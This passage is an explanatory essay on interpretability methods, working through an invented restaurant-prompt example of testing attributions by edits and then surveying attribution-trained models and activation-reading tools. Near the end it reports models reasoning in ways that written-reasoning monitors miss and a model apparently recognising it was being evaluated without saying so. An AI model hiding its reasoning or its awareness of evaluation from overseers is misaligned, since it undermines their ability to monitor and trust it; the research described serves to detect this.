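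Finally, because of all these gaps, a joint framework needs to treat a highlight, a graph link or a written explanation as only a suggestion until someone has run an edit that could prove it wrong.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose a restaurant's AI assistant receives a prompt of 20 sentences. Two say that the customer can't eat eggs, one says that the customer dislikes cream, and one names the dish, Quiche Lorraine, without listing its ingredients. The other 16 are unrelated. The assistant writes some reasoning and then usually advises against the dish, and the manager wants to know why.

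The manager first chooses the target, which is the share of 100 answers that advise against the dish, and the unit, which is the sentence. The baseline is an ordinary sentence such as "The customer prefers a table by the window."

Next, an attribution method produces a shortlist. It should remove several sentences at a time, because if it removes only one egg warning, the other can still affect the answer and both may look unimportant. Here it selects the two egg warnings, the dislike of cream and the name of the dish. The manager then tests the shortlist. All the numbers in the table are invented.

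| Edit | Answers advising against the dish |
|---|---|
| None | 96 of 100 |
| First egg warning replaced | 95 |
| Second egg warning replaced | 94 |
| Both egg warnings replaced | 22 |
| Dislike of cream replaced | 93 |
| Both warnings and dislike of cream replaced | 4 |
| The 16 unrelated sentences replaced | 95 |
| Both warnings replaced, original reasoning kept | 90 |
| "This quiche contains no eggs" added | 24 |
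| "This quiche contains no nuts" added | 95 |

Replacing just one of the warnings lowers the rate by only 1 or 2 points, but replacing both lowers it by 74. The interaction is 74 − 1 − 2 = 71 points, so either warning is enough on its own to keep the rate nearly unchanged. The dislike of cream makes no clear difference while the warnings are present. When both are replaced, it accounts for 18 of the remaining 22 points.

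If the tool had used leave-one-out and shortlisted only the sentence about cream, replacing everything else would have sharply lowered the rate, exposing the mistake.

Replacing both warnings but keeping the assistant's original reasoning lowers the rate by only 6 points, which could be chance, so the warnings affected the rate mainly through the reasoning.

The prompt never states that the quiche contains eggs. A knowledge graph could suggest this link, and a tool that reads activations, if the model's internals are available, might detect the concept of eggs at the dish's name. Neither would show that the answer depended on the link. The last two edits show that it did, because denying that the quiche contains eggs lowers the rate by 72 points, while a similar sentence about nuts has almost no effect.

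The display could join the two egg warnings with a bracket labelled "either is enough: −74 points, ±9 if both are replaced". The 16 unrelated sentences would be grey, with a note that they had no clear effect as a group. The link between quiche and eggs would appear in the margin as a fact from outside the prompt. The dish's name would only be outlined, because attribution identified it as a candidate but no edit replaced it. A line at the top would give the target, the baseline and the number of answers.

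These ten tests need 1,000 answers and a reliable way to judge them. That much work is reasonable for a failure that affects many customers but excessive for checking a single reply.

### Whether one method is enough

In this example, the edits provided all the evidence, and the other tools only suggested what to edit. A developer with a four-sentence prompt could skip the suggestions and test all 16 combinations of sentences. More panels can also confuse people, as ELIA's users reported. Karvonen and colleagues found that three activation-reading tools gave an AI observer no useful information beyond the conversation itself, which is another reason to doubt that adding tools helps.

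*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven co-authors, December 2025) describes a related change at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving specific problems directly and measuring progress with experiments. By that standard, an attribution map or graph belongs in a joint framework only if it helps users find confirmed causes with fewer model runs. A developer could measure this by comparing searches with and without each panel, using the same number of edits. A well-designed table of edits may well work better for short prompts, but some form of attribution is hard to avoid for a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

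### Models trained for attribution

Another approach is to change the model so that its attribution scores can be validly tested, as the company Guide Labs has done with Steerling-8B. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that methods applied after ordinary training can't guarantee faithful scores. For scores to be faithful, they require that the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance (agreement) and that the intervention be of a kind used in the model's training (validity).

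Most GPT-type models fail the second condition when a tool replaces words with zeros or padding tokens, because they were not trained to handle these gaps. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to restore masked tokens, so it learns to treat a mask as missing information. Its input attribution measures how the output logit changes when a mask replaces a token.

The model also divides each logit among more than 33,000 labelled concepts and reports what is left over:

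logit = Σ φ(concept) + ρ

Here φ is a concept's contribution and ρ is the part that no concept explains. The sum is exact because the network computes the logit by adding these terms. This decomposition could help with knowledge that isn't in the prompt, since a concept can contribute even if no input word names it. A concept's label may still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender.

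Steerling-8B was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized open models, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with smaller models, the penalty for adding concepts stayed small and did not grow with scale. These results are encouraging, but leading models are much larger than any in these experiments.

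Training for attribution also doesn't solve the problem of redundant text. If a tool masks one egg warning at a time, both warnings still score zero, so the scores satisfy the agreement condition for single masks but fail it for pairs. A joint framework would still need to test combinations, though masks familiar to the model would make the results easier to trust. With an ordinary model, natural replacement sentences serve a similar purpose.

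### Turning activations into text

Tools that read a model's internal states may matter more than prompt highlighting when the important information never appears in the text. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks' mechanisms. Since December 2026, the team has publicly prioritized work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

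Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Methods that trace influence through written reasoning will miss whatever the model leaves out. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations directly.

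The two approaches also share methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, to estimate how activations at each layer affect the output. In their tests, it found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

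Natural-language autoencoders instead write full descriptions of a model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from that description, with higher rewards for better reconstructions. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated but did not say so, which no highlighted word in the prompt could have shown on its own.

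The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent one can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, including changes to the prompt.
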